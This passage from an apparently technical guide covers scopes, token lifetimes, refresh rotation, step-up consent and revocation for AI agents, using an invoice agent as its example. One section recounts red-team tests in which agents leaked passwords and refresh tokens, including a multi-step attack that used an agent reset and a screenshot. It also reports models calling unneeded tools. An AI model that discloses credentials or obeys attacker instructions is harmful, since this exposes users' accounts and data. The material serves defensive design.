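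Someone other than the model can instead choose the limits and tell the model about them. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using seven models and 720 requests for private data such as bank balances and medical appointments. Without special instructions, the models called 1.72 times as many tools as the requests needed.

| Instruction in the prompt | Tools called, relative to tools needed | Needed tools that the model called |
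|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this exact list | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data and follow least privilege | 1.18 | 86% |
| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

Telling a model to follow least privilege reduced unnecessary calls, but the model also left out more of the tools it needed. The exact list did well on both counts, but only because the researchers already knew which tools were needed. Unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of spare tools added to that list. Asking questions may work better than the table suggests, since the questions went unanswered in the test.

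Vague wording also led the models to call 2.7 times as many tools as needed, whereas they called almost no unnecessary tools when a request was precise.

All of these limits were only written in a prompt, so a model could ignore them. The exact list worked on harmless requests, but a planted instruction might make the model disregard it. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to enforce the limits, and their results support this, because the models often broke limits they had just been given. Tu and Tu trained a small model to avoid using authority unnecessarily, which reduced such use from 4.56% to 0.79% of test runs, but they also recommend keeping external controls.

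The agent's prompt should still include the list of permissions that the system enforces, so that the agent doesn't waste steps on calls that will be blocked. Neither the prompt nor enforcement makes up for a list that is too broad, since the agent is likely to use any extra tools the list allows.

### Why a task may have no single smallest set

A task may have more than one correct set of scopes, so even a perfect method may not narrow the choice to one. Let T be the operations the task needs and A(F) the operations that a set of scopes F permits. F is sufficient if it permits every operation the task needs (T ⊆ A(F)), and minimal if no sufficient set G permits only some of the operations that F permits (A(G) ⊊ A(F)). Two sets can both be minimal if each permits an operation that the other doesn't.

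Xu gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. An agent that has to read information about a project can use either of two scopes:

| Scope | Operations permitted | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first scope gives the agent access to less, while the second lets it change less, so the choice depends on whether the company is more worried about leaks or unwanted changes.

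To see how common this is, Xu used the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, had more than one minimal set, compared with 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The difference shows how much the rate depends on how a vendor divides up its permissions. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these are not the rates that working agents would meet.

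Choosing between two minimal permissions can greatly change what an agent can do. Two Microsoft permissions are both minimal for listing and creating certain access grants, but one allows 355 operations and the other 11. Microsoft gives them the same privilege level, so comparing levels alone would not reveal the difference.

Models don't reliably choose well either. Xu offered six leading models both minimal and larger permission sets and told them to pick the one that granted the least extra authority. They picked a minimal set 99% of the time. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, so that a person decides which risk to accept.

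The smallest set can also vary with the route the agent takes to its goal.

### A first set for the invoice agent

Suppose the clerk's own role includes sending mail, editing stored invoices, deleting ledger entries and changing suppliers' bank details. A role ceiling would give the agent all of these, though it needs none of them. The company could start with this set instead:

| Service | Permission | Limits that a policy check enforces |
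|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read | Only the folder for suppliers' messages |
| Invoice store | Read | Only this month's invoices and last month's |
| Ledger | Read entries and record matches | Only this month's entries; no deletions |
| Payments | Read past payments and enter new ones | Only suppliers and bank accounts already on file; the amount must equal the matched invoice; one payment per invoice |

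The token's scopes can usually enforce the permissions in the second column. The payment limits in the third column deserve the most work, because paying the wrong account is the worst mistake this agent can make.

The policy check should compare the bank account with the supplier's record when the payment runs. If the clerk corrects the record at noon, the agent's next payment will have to use the new account. A forged email about a change of bank won't change the record because the agent can't edit it. A payment will still pass the check if a forged invoice gets into the store under a real supplier's name and the agent matches it, although the money will go to the real supplier.

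The ledger may also offer two minimal scopes. One might permit any change to this company's ledger, while the other permits only recording matches but also covers two sister companies. The second is better here because a wrong match is easy to reverse and the policy check can block access to the sister companies' ledgers.

That leaves the shared drive with suppliers' contracts, which the agent might need when an invoice matches nothing. The company can test whether it does by running the agent on a copy of last month's invoices, once with the drive and once without. If only three invoices in the trial need a contract, the drive should stay off the list. The agent can set those three aside for the clerk and finish the rest, and the company avoids exposing confidential contracts to a program that reads outside mail all day.

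## Setting token lifetimes and renewing them

A token's lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, and it can determine how soon access ends after it is revoked. Many services check a token without contacting the authorization server, so they accept it until it expires, even if the user has withdrawn consent. A shorter lifetime helps in both cases, but the agent has to renew its access more often, and any renewal can fail.

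### What a shorter lifetime buys and costs

If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any moment of its lifetime, the stolen token has half its lifetime left on average. For a task of length D and tokens of lifetime L, the agent needs D/L - 1 renewals per service if L divides evenly into D. The invoice task lasts 360 minutes, so 15-minute tokens need 360/15 - 1 = 23 renewals for each of its four services.

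The last two columns of this table give the chance that at least one renewal fails during the task, assuming each renewal fails independently at the rate shown. They use the same formula as the earlier calculation for false denials.

| Token lifetime | Average time left after theft | Renewals per service | Renewals for four services | At least one failure, at 0.1% each | At least one failure, at 1% each |
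|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 | 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 23 | 92 | 9% | 60% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 71 | 284 | 25% | 94% |

Shortening the token lifetime from 60 minutes to 15 cuts the average time a thief can use a stolen token by 22.5 minutes and adds 72 renewals. Going from 15 minutes to 5 cuts only another 5 minutes and adds 192 renewals, so the first reduction is the better trade-off. Even with a 5-minute lifetime, the thief has an average of 2.5 minutes, which is plenty of time for a script to enter a payment, so the agent still needs limits on whom it can pay.

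The failure rates are assumptions, and failed renewals can cluster just as false denials do. If one authorization server issues all four tokens, an outage will block all four renewals at once.

Renewing early prevents many of these stops. An agent that renews a 60-minute token after 50 minutes needs seven renewals per service instead of five, but it has ten minutes to retry if the first attempt fails. If a second attempt also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first, one renewal in 10,000 fails twice, and the chance of at least one failure in 284 renewals drops from 94% to about 3%. A five-minute token leaves much less time to retry, and no renewal schedule can keep it valid through a ten-minute outage.

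Default lifetimes vary widely. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three protocols for communication between agents. Tokens in CORAL last 24 hours by default. ACP's guidelines recommend short-lived tokens but don't require them. Google's A2A doesn't enforce an expiry, and its tokens sometimes last for hours. The A2A findings come from earlier literature, since the paper tested only the other two protocols. A 24-hour token would let the invoice agent finish without renewing, but a thief who copied it would have 12 hours on average to use it. Administrators can often change a default, so it is safest to plan around the lifetime that the authorization server reports when it issues a token, usually in a field called `expires_in`.

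### Silent renewal and renewal by a person

Silent renewal takes little time. If each renewal took half a second, 284 of them would add less than two and a half minutes to the six hours, and the agent's software could do most of them in the background.

When a person has to renew the agent's tokens, the agent stops if a token expires while that person is away. Suppose the clerk starts the invoice agent at 6 p.m. with 60-minute tokens and goes home at 6:30. The agent would finish at midnight if it had refresh tokens. Without them, it stops at 7 p.m. with five-sixths of the work left and waits 14 hours for the clerk to return at 9 a.m. Five-minute tokens would be impractical if the clerk had to renew them, since that would mean logging in 284 times, or about once every 76 seconds.

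In *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, Dawson (2026) reported in February that major MCP clients (the software that connects agents to MCP services), including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't explicitly asking for refresh tokens. Some authorization servers issue these tokens only if the client requests a scope called `offline_access`, and the clients didn't know which servers supported it. As a result, users had to log in again more often than necessary.

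The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol adopted Dawson's guidance. Its rules on refresh tokens, together with those in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), are:

| Who | Rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit | Must |
| Client | State in its registration data that it can use refresh tokens | Should |
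| Client | Request `offline_access` if the authorization server lists that scope | May |
| Client | Assume that it will receive a refresh token | Must not |
| Service | List `offline_access` among the scopes it requires | Should not |
| Authorization server | Issue short-lived access tokens | Should |
| Authorization server | Rotate refresh tokens for public clients | Must |

A public client is a program that can't store its own credentials securely, such as an app on a user's laptop. The rules don't define "short-lived" in minutes.

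The authorization server makes the final decision on issuing refresh tokens because they are valuable to attackers. Dawson points out that clients report their own capabilities, so a malicious client could register as supporting refresh tokens just to obtain one. A server may therefore issue them only to clients on an approved list. A company whose agent gets no refresh token should check the authorization server's policy as well as the agent's settings.

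### Rotating refresh tokens

A refresh token that never changes can give a thief access for as long as the authorization server honors it. Rotation replaces it at every renewal:

1. The agent sends its current refresh token, R1, to the authorization server.
2. The server returns a new access token and a new refresh token, R2, and stops accepting R1.
3. The agent saves R2 and deletes R1.
4. If anyone presents R1 again, the server treats this as a sign that two parties hold copies. It can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes R2 as well, and the user has to log in again.

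Suppose a thief copies R1 and uses it before the agent does. The thief receives R2, but the agent still has R1 and will present it at its next renewal, which exposes the theft. A second benefit of short access tokens is that this happens sooner, within 15 minutes for 15-minute tokens compared with up to an hour for 60-minute ones. But if the thief copies the refresh token just before the task ends, the agent may never renew again, and the thief can keep renewing unnoticed.

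Rotation can also cause false theft detections when an agent's own workers share a refresh token. Suppose the invoice agent splits the ledger work among four workers that share R1. The access token expires, and two workers read R1 from storage at almost the same moment. The first exchanges it for R2. When the second presents R1, the server treats the reuse as theft and revokes the whole series, so all four workers lose access to the ledger.

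More frequent renewal makes a lockout more likely. If workers collided in 1% of renewals, the chance of being locked out of the ledger during the task would be about 5% with 60-minute tokens and 51% with 5-minute tokens.

A single worker can also lock itself out if the connection drops before R2 arrives, because it will then retry with R1, as the earlier advice about retrying suggests. Some authorization servers accept the old refresh token for a short grace period, which solves the problem for quick retries but also lets a thief use the token during that period. The more reliable fix for parallel workers is to let one process hold the refresh token, do all the renewals and pass access tokens to the others. Alternatively, each worker can have its own grant and refresh token, which requires more logins at the start.

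### The Salesloft Drift theft

A large theft in 2025 showed that short-lived access tokens offer little protection once a thief has refresh tokens. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, held OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' other software. According to Salesloft's account, reported by SecurityWeek, an attacker had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens.

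*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, gave the first detailed account of the attack. From August 8 or earlier until at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of customer records from Salesforce, then searched them for passwords and access keys to other systems. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*).

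On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access token and refresh token for Drift. The attacks then stopped, according to Google. Revocation also cut off legitimate customers, and SecurityWeek reports that the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft returned on September 7.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens. Anyone able to use a refresh token could have replaced an expired access token, so shortening access token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes would probably have made little difference over ten days.

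Okta, which sells identity software, blames the long life of the tokens, many of which Drift's customers had authorized months earlier. A fixed expiry date for each refresh token might have helped some customers, but only if the token had expired before the theft ended, and every customer would have had to consent again at each expiry. Larsen and colleagues also advised companies to set session timeouts in Salesforce to limit how long a compromised session lasts. This is sensible, but it would not recover the passwords and keys the attacker had already found.

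### Alternatives to very short lifetimes

A company can make stolen tokens harder to use, or cancel them quickly, without making the agent renew every few minutes.

One way to prevent someone from using a copied token is to bind each token to a cryptographic key. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a standard for this called DPoP (Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession). The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server ties the access token to the public key, and the software signs every request with the private key. The service checks both the token and the signature, so a copied token is useless without the private key.

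*AI Identity* argues that this matters more for agents because their tokens usually last longer than tokens from human logins and pass through more intermediaries, such as tool servers and other agents. Binding protects less against a thief who breaks into the place that stores both the token and the key. It doesn't protect against planted instructions, because the agent's own software will sign the harmful request. The Model Context Protocol's core list of standards doesn't include DPoP, so a company has to check whether each service supports it.

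Revoking tokens promptly addresses a different problem, the delay between a decision to withdraw access and its enforcement by services. *AI Identity* describes a system in which the authorization server notifies a service as soon as the server decides that access should end, and the service stops accepting the token. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, one version of this, lets a service refuse a token before it expires if, for example, an administrator has disabled the user's account.

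This makes longer tokens safer, but only if someone notices that something is wrong. A thief can use an access token until it expires, or until the company detects the theft and the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first. If nobody discovers the theft, only expiry stops the token from working. In the Drift case, CyberScoop dates Salesloft's first alert to August 19, at least 11 days after the attacker began using the tokens. Even revoking them within one second of that alert would not have protected the data already taken.

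### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent can also give a credential away. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests by Okta's threat intelligence team on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. In one test, an agent running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed without the usual safety restrictions, had to fill in an inquiry form on a mock business website. It put its entire store of credentials, including passwords and a GitHub access token, in the email field, although nobody had asked it to disclose them.

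Another test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model with ordinary safeguards. The team assumed that the user had given the agent full access to a computer, including Apple's password store, and that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account through which the user controlled it. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be insecure.
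2. The agent agreed that this was wise and displayed a refresh token in a terminal window on the computer.
3. The attacker reset the agent, which then had no record of having displayed the token.
4. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop, and the agent sent one to Telegram with the token visible in it.

In a third case, an agent handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account and then warned that the user should revoke it.

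Kirk and Daly report individual cases, not how often such disclosures happen. Some of the Claude-based agents they tested refused similar requests, and the screenshot attack started from unusually broad access. Even so, these examples show why putting a refresh token in a secure password store is not enough if the agent can open the store.

A credential broker avoids this by holding the refresh token where the agent can't read it. Auth0 sells one called Token Vault, which stores refresh tokens and issues access tokens with limited scopes when software requests them. An agent could still leak an access token, but it would be usable only until it expired. In a stricter design, the broker adds the access token to the agent's outgoing requests, so the model never receives any credential.

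The first login can also bypass the model. Arcade, another vendor, describes an MCP feature that pauses a tool and sends the user to an external browser to enter a password or approve access. Without a feature like this, an agent may ask the user to type a password into the chat, as OpenClaw did in another of Okta's tests.

A broker also solves the problem of parallel workers, since it is the only program that uses the refresh token. But it puts many credentials in one place, which is what made Drift a valuable target. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens for any organization linked to Drift. Whoever runs a broker should therefore keep different customers' or departments' tokens under separate keys, and test how quickly the broker can revoke them all.

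### When the token and the task end at different times

A token expires after a fixed time, which rarely matches how long the task takes. If the invoice agent had a single six-hour token and the task took seven hours, the agent would lose access with an hour of work left. If it finished in four, anyone holding the token would have two more hours of access to the company's payments. A longer lifetime makes the agent less likely to lose access mid-task, but it also leaves the token usable for longer after the task ends.

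Silent renewal lets the agent keep going for as long as the work takes, but the refresh token might outlive the task by months, whereas the last access token might outlive it by only a few minutes. In an example from Okta, a task ends on day 10, the employee responsible leaves on day 30, and the agent reads customer data on day 45 with a token valid for 90 days. Okta, citing the software security group OWASP, also says that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. That figure is at best a rough guide, because it is secondhand and Okta has a commercial interest in the problem.

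*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found almost no work on retiring a token when the authority behind it lapses. Most of the work it covered treated credentials as configuration settings, with no planned end to their use.

The obvious remedy is to end the grant when the task ends. The software that runs the agent records which credentials belong to the task and revokes them when the agent reports that it has finished. It should also set a deadline for revoking them in case the agent crashes or otherwise fails to report. The deadline has to allow for a slow run, so it will usually be much later than the normal finish.

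Revoking the credentials may still leave some work in motion. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain what common ways of stopping an agent leave behind:

| Step | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | Sometimes only the task's listed status | The underlying work, subtasks and messages already sent |
| Stop the agent's process | That process | Remote tasks, scheduled jobs and credentials held elsewhere |
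| Revoke the token | Use of that token | Credentials derived from it and work a service has already accepted |

Suppose the invoice agent schedules a payment for 5 p.m. and finishes at 3 p.m. If the payments service doesn't check the token again after accepting the instruction, revoking the token at 3:01 won't stop the payment. Usually the clerk wants the payment to go through. But if the clerk stopped the agent because of a forged invoice, someone would also have to cancel the payment in the payments service.

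Zhu and Wang propose a shutdown method with two main steps. The system first stops issuing new authority under the old grant. Each service then sets up a barrier that refuses later actions relying on that grant, and accounts for the actions it accepted earlier. In their tests, an action the agent had already scheduled still took effect in two runs that only canceled the task and in one that only stopped new authority. The action failed in the two runs that also had a barrier at the service. The tests used no real service providers, so they confirm the logic of the method but don't show that existing services can follow it.

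If a service can't confirm that the old work has ended, their method reports the result as indeterminate and does not count a timeout as success. A company without such a system can do the same manually by listing the scheduled jobs and pending payments at each service and marking the ones it can't confirm have ended.

### Choosing a lifetime

The procedure below sets a separate token lifetime for each service, because a thief can do far more with some tokens than with others. The suggested numbers are starting points based on judgment rather than findings.

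1. **Test renewal with nobody present.** Let the agent run past at least one expiry at every service. This will show which services really renew silently, whatever their documentation promises.
2. **Plan around any service that needs a person.** Give its token a lifetime that covers a slow run, or schedule that part of the work for when the person is there. A longer token is more useful to a thief, so its scopes should be especially narrow.
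3. **Set the other lifetimes by the harm a thief could do.** Sixty minutes is a reasonable start for reading ordinary records, and 15 minutes for moving money or making changes that nobody can reverse. Five minutes makes sense only where renewal is very reliable and a few minutes of extra access would matter.
4. **Check the total number of renewals.** Multiply it by the measured failure rate after retries. For small rates, the result is close to the share of runs that will stop.
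5. **Give renewal to one process or a broker.** Test it with several workers running and with a lost reply from the authorization server.
6. **Set an end for the whole grant.** Revoke it when the task finishes, with a deadline of perhaps one and a half times the expected duration. Then check for work that the services have already accepted.

For the invoice agent, this gives 15-minute tokens for payments and 60-minute tokens for mail, the invoice store and the ledger. Each run needs 38 renewals, 23 for payments and 15 for the other three services combined. If renewals fail once in 1,000 attempts even after retries, nearly 4% of runs will stop. To bring that below 1%, the company needs a failure rate lower than about one in 3,800. Lengthening the payment tokens to 60 minutes would not be enough, because each run would still need 20 renewals and about 2% of runs would stop. The deadline for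 the whole grant would be nine hours.

If the test showed that the payments service didn't issue refresh tokens, the company could still run most of the job overnight. The agent would match invoices to the ledger while the clerk was away. The next morning, the clerk would log in to the payments service so that the agent could enter payments for the invoices now due.

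## Asking for more access during a task

Renewing a token keeps an agent's existing permissions active, but it can't add one the user never approved. If the invoice agent turns out to need another permission, it has to ask. Whether the request succeeds depends on the service, the client software that connects the agent to it, and whether the clerk is there to answer.

### How step-up authorization works

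The Model Context Protocol's version of July 28, 2026 sets out how a client should widen its access after a refusal. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) describes that version as current in September, and the working draft on the Model Context Protocol's website keeps the same steps. Suppose the invoice agent has been reading the ledger and now tries to record its first match:

1. The agent makes the call with a token whose only scope is `ledger:read`.
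2. The ledger service refuses with a 403 `insufficient_scope` error and names the scope the call needs, `ledger:write`.
3. The client combines the named scope with those it has already requested from this service, which gives `ledger:read` and `ledger:write`.
4. The client sends the clerk's browser to the authorization server to ask for both, and the clerk approves or declines.
5. The client retries the call with the new token. If the service still refuses after a few attempts, the client treats the refusal as permanent.

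The protocol doesn't specify how many attempts count as "a few". It recommends that clients track attempts for each combination of service and operation, so that a call that keeps failing can't repeatedly open the clerk's browser. Services must also recognize when a broad scope includes a narrow one. Otherwise a token for the whole ledger could fail a check for `ledger:read`, and the clerk would see an unnecessary prompt.

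Step-up only makes sense if the agent starts with few permissions. When a client first connects, it should request the scopes named in the service's initial refusal. If the service names none, the client requests every scope on the service's published list. Under the protocol, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but if a service publishes its full catalog there, clients will ask for everything at once. Whoever sets up the agent should therefore read the first consent screen.

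### The WunderGraph loop

Failing to combine old and new scopes can make an agent unusable. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes what happened when the software company WunderGraph gave each tool on its MCP server its own scope. Reading the list of employees required `employees:read`, and updating an employee's mood required `employees:write`. The test used the official example client from the protocol's TypeScript development kit. The client connected with read access, fetched the list, and then tried an update.

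| Step | What happened | Scope on the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client tried the update, and the server refused, naming `employees:write` | `employees:read` |
| 2 | The browser asked for consent, and the client requested only the named scope | `employees:write` |
| 3 | The next request that needed read access failed, and the server named `employees:read` | `employees:write` |
| 4 | The browser asked for consent again, and the client again requested only the named scope | `employees:read` |
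| 5 | The client returned to step 1 | `employees:read` |

The browser kept opening for as long as the test ran. Soormally traced the fault to a line of code that replaced the client's stored scopes with the new one instead of adding to them. A strict retry limit would have ended the loop after a few prompts, but the update would still have failed.

The client was arguably following the rules of the time. The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made servers responsible for preserving old permissions. It recommended that a refusal list the client's existing relevant scopes along with the missing ones, and it didn't specify whether clients should add the listed scopes to their old ones or replace them. WunderGraph's server listed only the scopes the operation needed, in line with the underlying OAuth standard and the protocol's own security advice.

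Soormally argued that the client should combine old and new scopes, because a server can determine what each operation requires but has to inspect the client's token to find out which scopes the client already has. WunderGraph proposed three clarifications: refusals should describe only the current operation, clients should add new scopes to old ones, and a named scope should be necessary for the call, but the client may request others too. The July 2026 version is consistent with all three and explicitly makes the client responsible for accumulating scopes.

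The change is easy to miss because the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists dozens of differences from the November version, omits it. Clients written for the old rules may still be in use. For these clients, WunderGraph added a server setting, off by default, that includes the token's existing scopes in each refusal. A company that controls its own server can do the same until its clients are updated.

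This fault would affect the invoice agent badly because it alternates between reading ledger entries and recording matches. If it alternated 60 reads with 60 writes, and each succeeded after its prompt, a client that replaced its old scopes with each new one would trigger 120 prompts for the ledger alone, while a client that added new scopes to the old ones would trigger two.

### Clients that don't ask

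Some clients have not let users approve more access during a task. In February 2026, gurudatta-stripe reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that version 2.4.21 of the coding tool Cursor displayed the insufficient-scope error but gave the user no way to approve the missing scope. The user had to log out completely and consent again from the beginning.

The Cursor staff member who replied had trouble finding a server to test with, because every server they used gave the agent the same permissions as the user's account. If this one person's experience is typical, few clients have had to handle step-up often. It is unclear whether Cursor has since fixed the problem.

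A request for more access can also fail when the server puts its refusal somewhere the client doesn't look. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, points out that the documentation for OpenAI's Apps SDK told servers to put the authorization error inside a normal tool result, while the protocol calls for a 403 response. A client that looks for only one of these may treat the other as a failed tool call and give up. OpenAI may have changed its guidance since.

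Refresh tokens can also keep a client from asking the user for more access. WorkOS mentions reports of a client that held a valid refresh token and never showed the user the request. The client probably renewed its token, received the same scopes and was refused again. In June 2026, koic (2026) added step-up to the protocol's Ruby development kit. The kit avoids this problem by skipping the refresh token and going straight to a new authorization request, then retries the call once.

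These reports are too few to show how common the problems are, and some may be out of date. A company can test its own client in a few minutes by connecting the agent with read access, having it attempt a harmless write, and checking whether a consent prompt appears and the write goes through. It should then repeat the original read, which would have exposed WunderGraph's fault immediately.

### How many prompts to expect

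Under the Model Context Protocol, a service that knows a call needs two more scopes should name both in the same refusal. If it names them one at a time, the clerk has to approve twice for a single operation. And if the client retries only once, the call fails at the second refusal, even though the clerk would have approved both scopes.

Naming scopes together reduces the prompts for one call, but the number of prompts in a whole task depends on how the company groups its requests. The invoice agent needs six permissions in total, to read from all four services and write to two of them. Suppose it reads mail, invoices and the ledger from the start, records its first match after one hour, and starts on payments after five and a half hours. Each authorization request covers one service, so even a clerk who approves everything in advance will see four consent screens.

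The last column uses the earlier overnight schedule, with a 6 p.m. start and the clerk away from 6:30 p.m. until 9 a.m. I assume that the clerk answers prompts immediately while at work and never has to log in just to renew a token.

| When the agent asks | Prompts at the start | Prompts later | Total | Work finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 4 | 0 | 4 | Midnight |
| Everything except payments at the start | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9:30 a.m. |
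| A bundle for each stage of work | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 p.m. |
| One scope at a time | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 p.m. |

The stages in the third row are comparing records, recording matches and making payments. Asking stage by stage takes only one fewer prompt than asking for each scope separately, and either way the agent is idle from 7 p.m., when it first needs to write to the ledger. The timing of the first prompt after the clerk has gone home matters more here than the total number of prompts.

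Asking for every permission at the start is fastest, but the agent then holds payment permission for five and a half hours while it reads mail from outside the company. Asking for everything except payments avoids that without adding a prompt. The agent still gets permission to record matches an hour before it needs it, but this is a small risk because a wrong match is easy to reverse. The agent finishes nine and a half hours later than it would with every permission, but nearly all the work is done when the clerk arrives, and the payments still go out that morning.

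This is the best of the four approaches for the invoice agent. It should also work for other long tasks if the agent asks at the start for all the access that would do little harm if misused, and requests the dangerous permission at a time when someone will be there. A task with several dangerous permissions will need more prompts, although the agent can reduce the waiting by asking for them together.

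The agent can't predict some of the access it will need at the start, such as access to the suppliers' contracts. If it lists all the invoices that require a contract before asking, the clerk gets one prompt for three such invoices instead of up to three, and can see why the agent is asking.

### When the service wants a recent login

More scopes don't help when a service refuses a call because the clerk's login is too old or too weak. Bertocci and Campbell's protocol for that case, described earlier, also lets the service specify in its 401 refusal what kind of login it requires. An online shop, for instance, might require a stronger login for purchases above a certain amount. The client passes these requirements to the authorization server, which asks the user to log in again.

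If the token also lacks a scope, the service may list the missing scope in the same refusal. The clerk can then log in and approve the extra access in one visit. A client that checks for missing scopes only after a 403 would overlook the listed scope and have to send the clerk back.

The protocol also guards against a loop much like WunderGraph's. Suppose the payments service requires a hardware security key and the clerk doesn't have one. If the authorization server issued a token anyway, the payments service would refuse it and the client would keep requesting new ones. Bertocci and Campbell say that the authorization server should instead fail the request with a specific error, `unmet_authentication_requirements`, so that the client can stop retrying.

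MCP hasn't adopted this protocol, but WorkOS suggests that a service can get a fresh login through URL mode elicitation. This MCP feature pauses the call and gives the clerk a link to open in a browser. In the July 2026 version of MCP, the client gets the outcome by retrying the original request.

The protocol requires the service to verify the identity of whoever opens the link. Otherwise an attacker could start a request under their own account and send the link to the clerk, whose login would then count toward the attacker's request. The recommended way is to compare the user named in the agent's token with the user logged in to the browser. The protocol also forbids services from using this feature in place of ordinary authorization, so the agent still needs a valid token with the right scopes.

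### Reaching a user who is away

Step-up normally opens a browser on the computer where the agent's client runs, which is no use if the clerk has gone home. *Client-initiated backchannel authentication*, or CIBA, sends the request to a separate device, usually a phone. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define it as follows:

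1. The client tells the authorization server which user it wants to reach and which scopes it needs, and it can attach a short message.
2. The authorization server immediately returns a reference number and an expiry time, then contacts the user's phone.
3. The user logs in on the phone and approves or declines.
4. The client gets the result by checking repeatedly, by checking after a notification, or by receiving the tokens directly.

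Suppose the company had chosen to have the agent request access stage by stage. With CIBA, the clerk could approve ledger writing from the train at 7 p.m., and the agent would carry on instead of waiting 14 hours. At about 11:30 p.m. it would reach the payments stage and send another request, probably to someone asleep. The work would finish at about 9:30 a.m., no earlier than if the agent had asked for everything except payments at the start. CIBA helps most with needs that nobody could foresee.

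The default settings may not suit a long wait. In the example from Fernandez and colleagues, the request expires after 120 seconds, so a clerk who checks the phone every 20 minutes would probably miss it. Sending a new request every two minutes would produce ten prompts between checks, and people who get that many may stop reading them. The client can ask for a longer expiry instead, although the authorization server decides whether to allow it. It is also better for the server to notify the client of the result than for the client to check repeatedly. At the default minimum interval of five seconds, a client could check 720 times in an hour.

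The short message is supposed to appear on both devices, so the user can confirm that the request on the phone came from the activity on the computer. A clerk on a train can't see the computer, but the company could show the clerk a reference when the task starts and repeat it in every later request. The message has to be short, so it can't replace a proper description of what the agent wants to do.

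CIBA lets a program send prompts to someone who isn't expecting them, which an attacker could exploit. Some authorization servers therefore require a *user code*, a secret that the user gives the client before each request. The client must not store the code, so an unattended agent could not provide it. Fernandez and colleagues say that clients that have already established a secure connection with the user should typically be exempt. A company planning to use CIBA overnight needs to confirm that its agent qualifies for this exemption.

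CIBA isn't on MCP's list of standards either. The company would need an authorization server that supports it and a client that uses it when no one answers a browser prompt.

### Agents with no user

Some agents run on a schedule under their own account, with no user to ask for approval. When a call fails because the agent lacks a scope, the Model Context Protocol lets the client either request that scope (step-up authorization) or abandon the call immediately. Every request will fail unless an administrator has already allowed the scope.

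Such an agent should try once at most, record the operation and the scopes named in the refusal, and move on to work that doesn't depend on them. An administrator can then review the record and decide whether to change the agent's permissions before the next run. Refusals that list every missing scope are even more valuable here, because a nightly agent that learns of one per run would need three nights to discover three.

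A demand for a recent login is harder to satisfy because an agent acting on its own behalf has no user login to refresh. The company has to either have a person perform the operation or arrange for the service to accept other evidence, such as a signed approval from earlier in the day.

### Access that only grows

Step-up adds permissions but has no way to remove them. By the end of the task, the invoice agent has all six permissions no matter how it asked for them, including some it finished using hours earlier. Yu and colleagues call this pattern Monotonic On-Demand.

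The rule for combining scopes can lead a client to ask again for a permission the user has refused. In one place, the Model Context Protocol instructs clients to keep the scopes they were previously granted, but its step-by-step instructions refer to the scopes they previously *requested*. Suppose the agent asks to record matches and delete entries in the ledger, and the clerk approves only the first. If the agent later needs to export a report, a client that follows the instructions literally will request permission to delete entries as well as to export, and a hurried clerk might approve both. Clients should leave out scopes the user has declined unless the current call needs them.

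A client can limit how often it uses its most powerful token. Bertocci and Campbell note that it may be better to keep an older token for routine calls and a newer, more powerful one for the calls that require it. The invoice agent could read the ledger with one token and record matches with another. A thief who copied the first token couldn't change anything, though an attacker who controlled the agent could still use both.

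Requesting fewer scopes at the next renewal has a similar weakness, because the refresh token can usually obtain the wider access again. To remove a permission for good, the company has to revoke the grant and have the clerk approve a smaller one. The extra prompt is rarely worthwhile just to remove permission to read invoices. Payment permission can be removed without another prompt, because the agent makes its payments last and the company can revoke that grant as soon as they are done.

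## Resuming work after access fails

Once an agent regains access, it has to work out where it stopped. This is easy if the service refused the last call. It is harder if the connection dropped just after the agent sent a payment, because the payment may have gone through even though the agent got no reply. The approval for the payment may also have changed while the agent was waiting.

### What to save when the work stops

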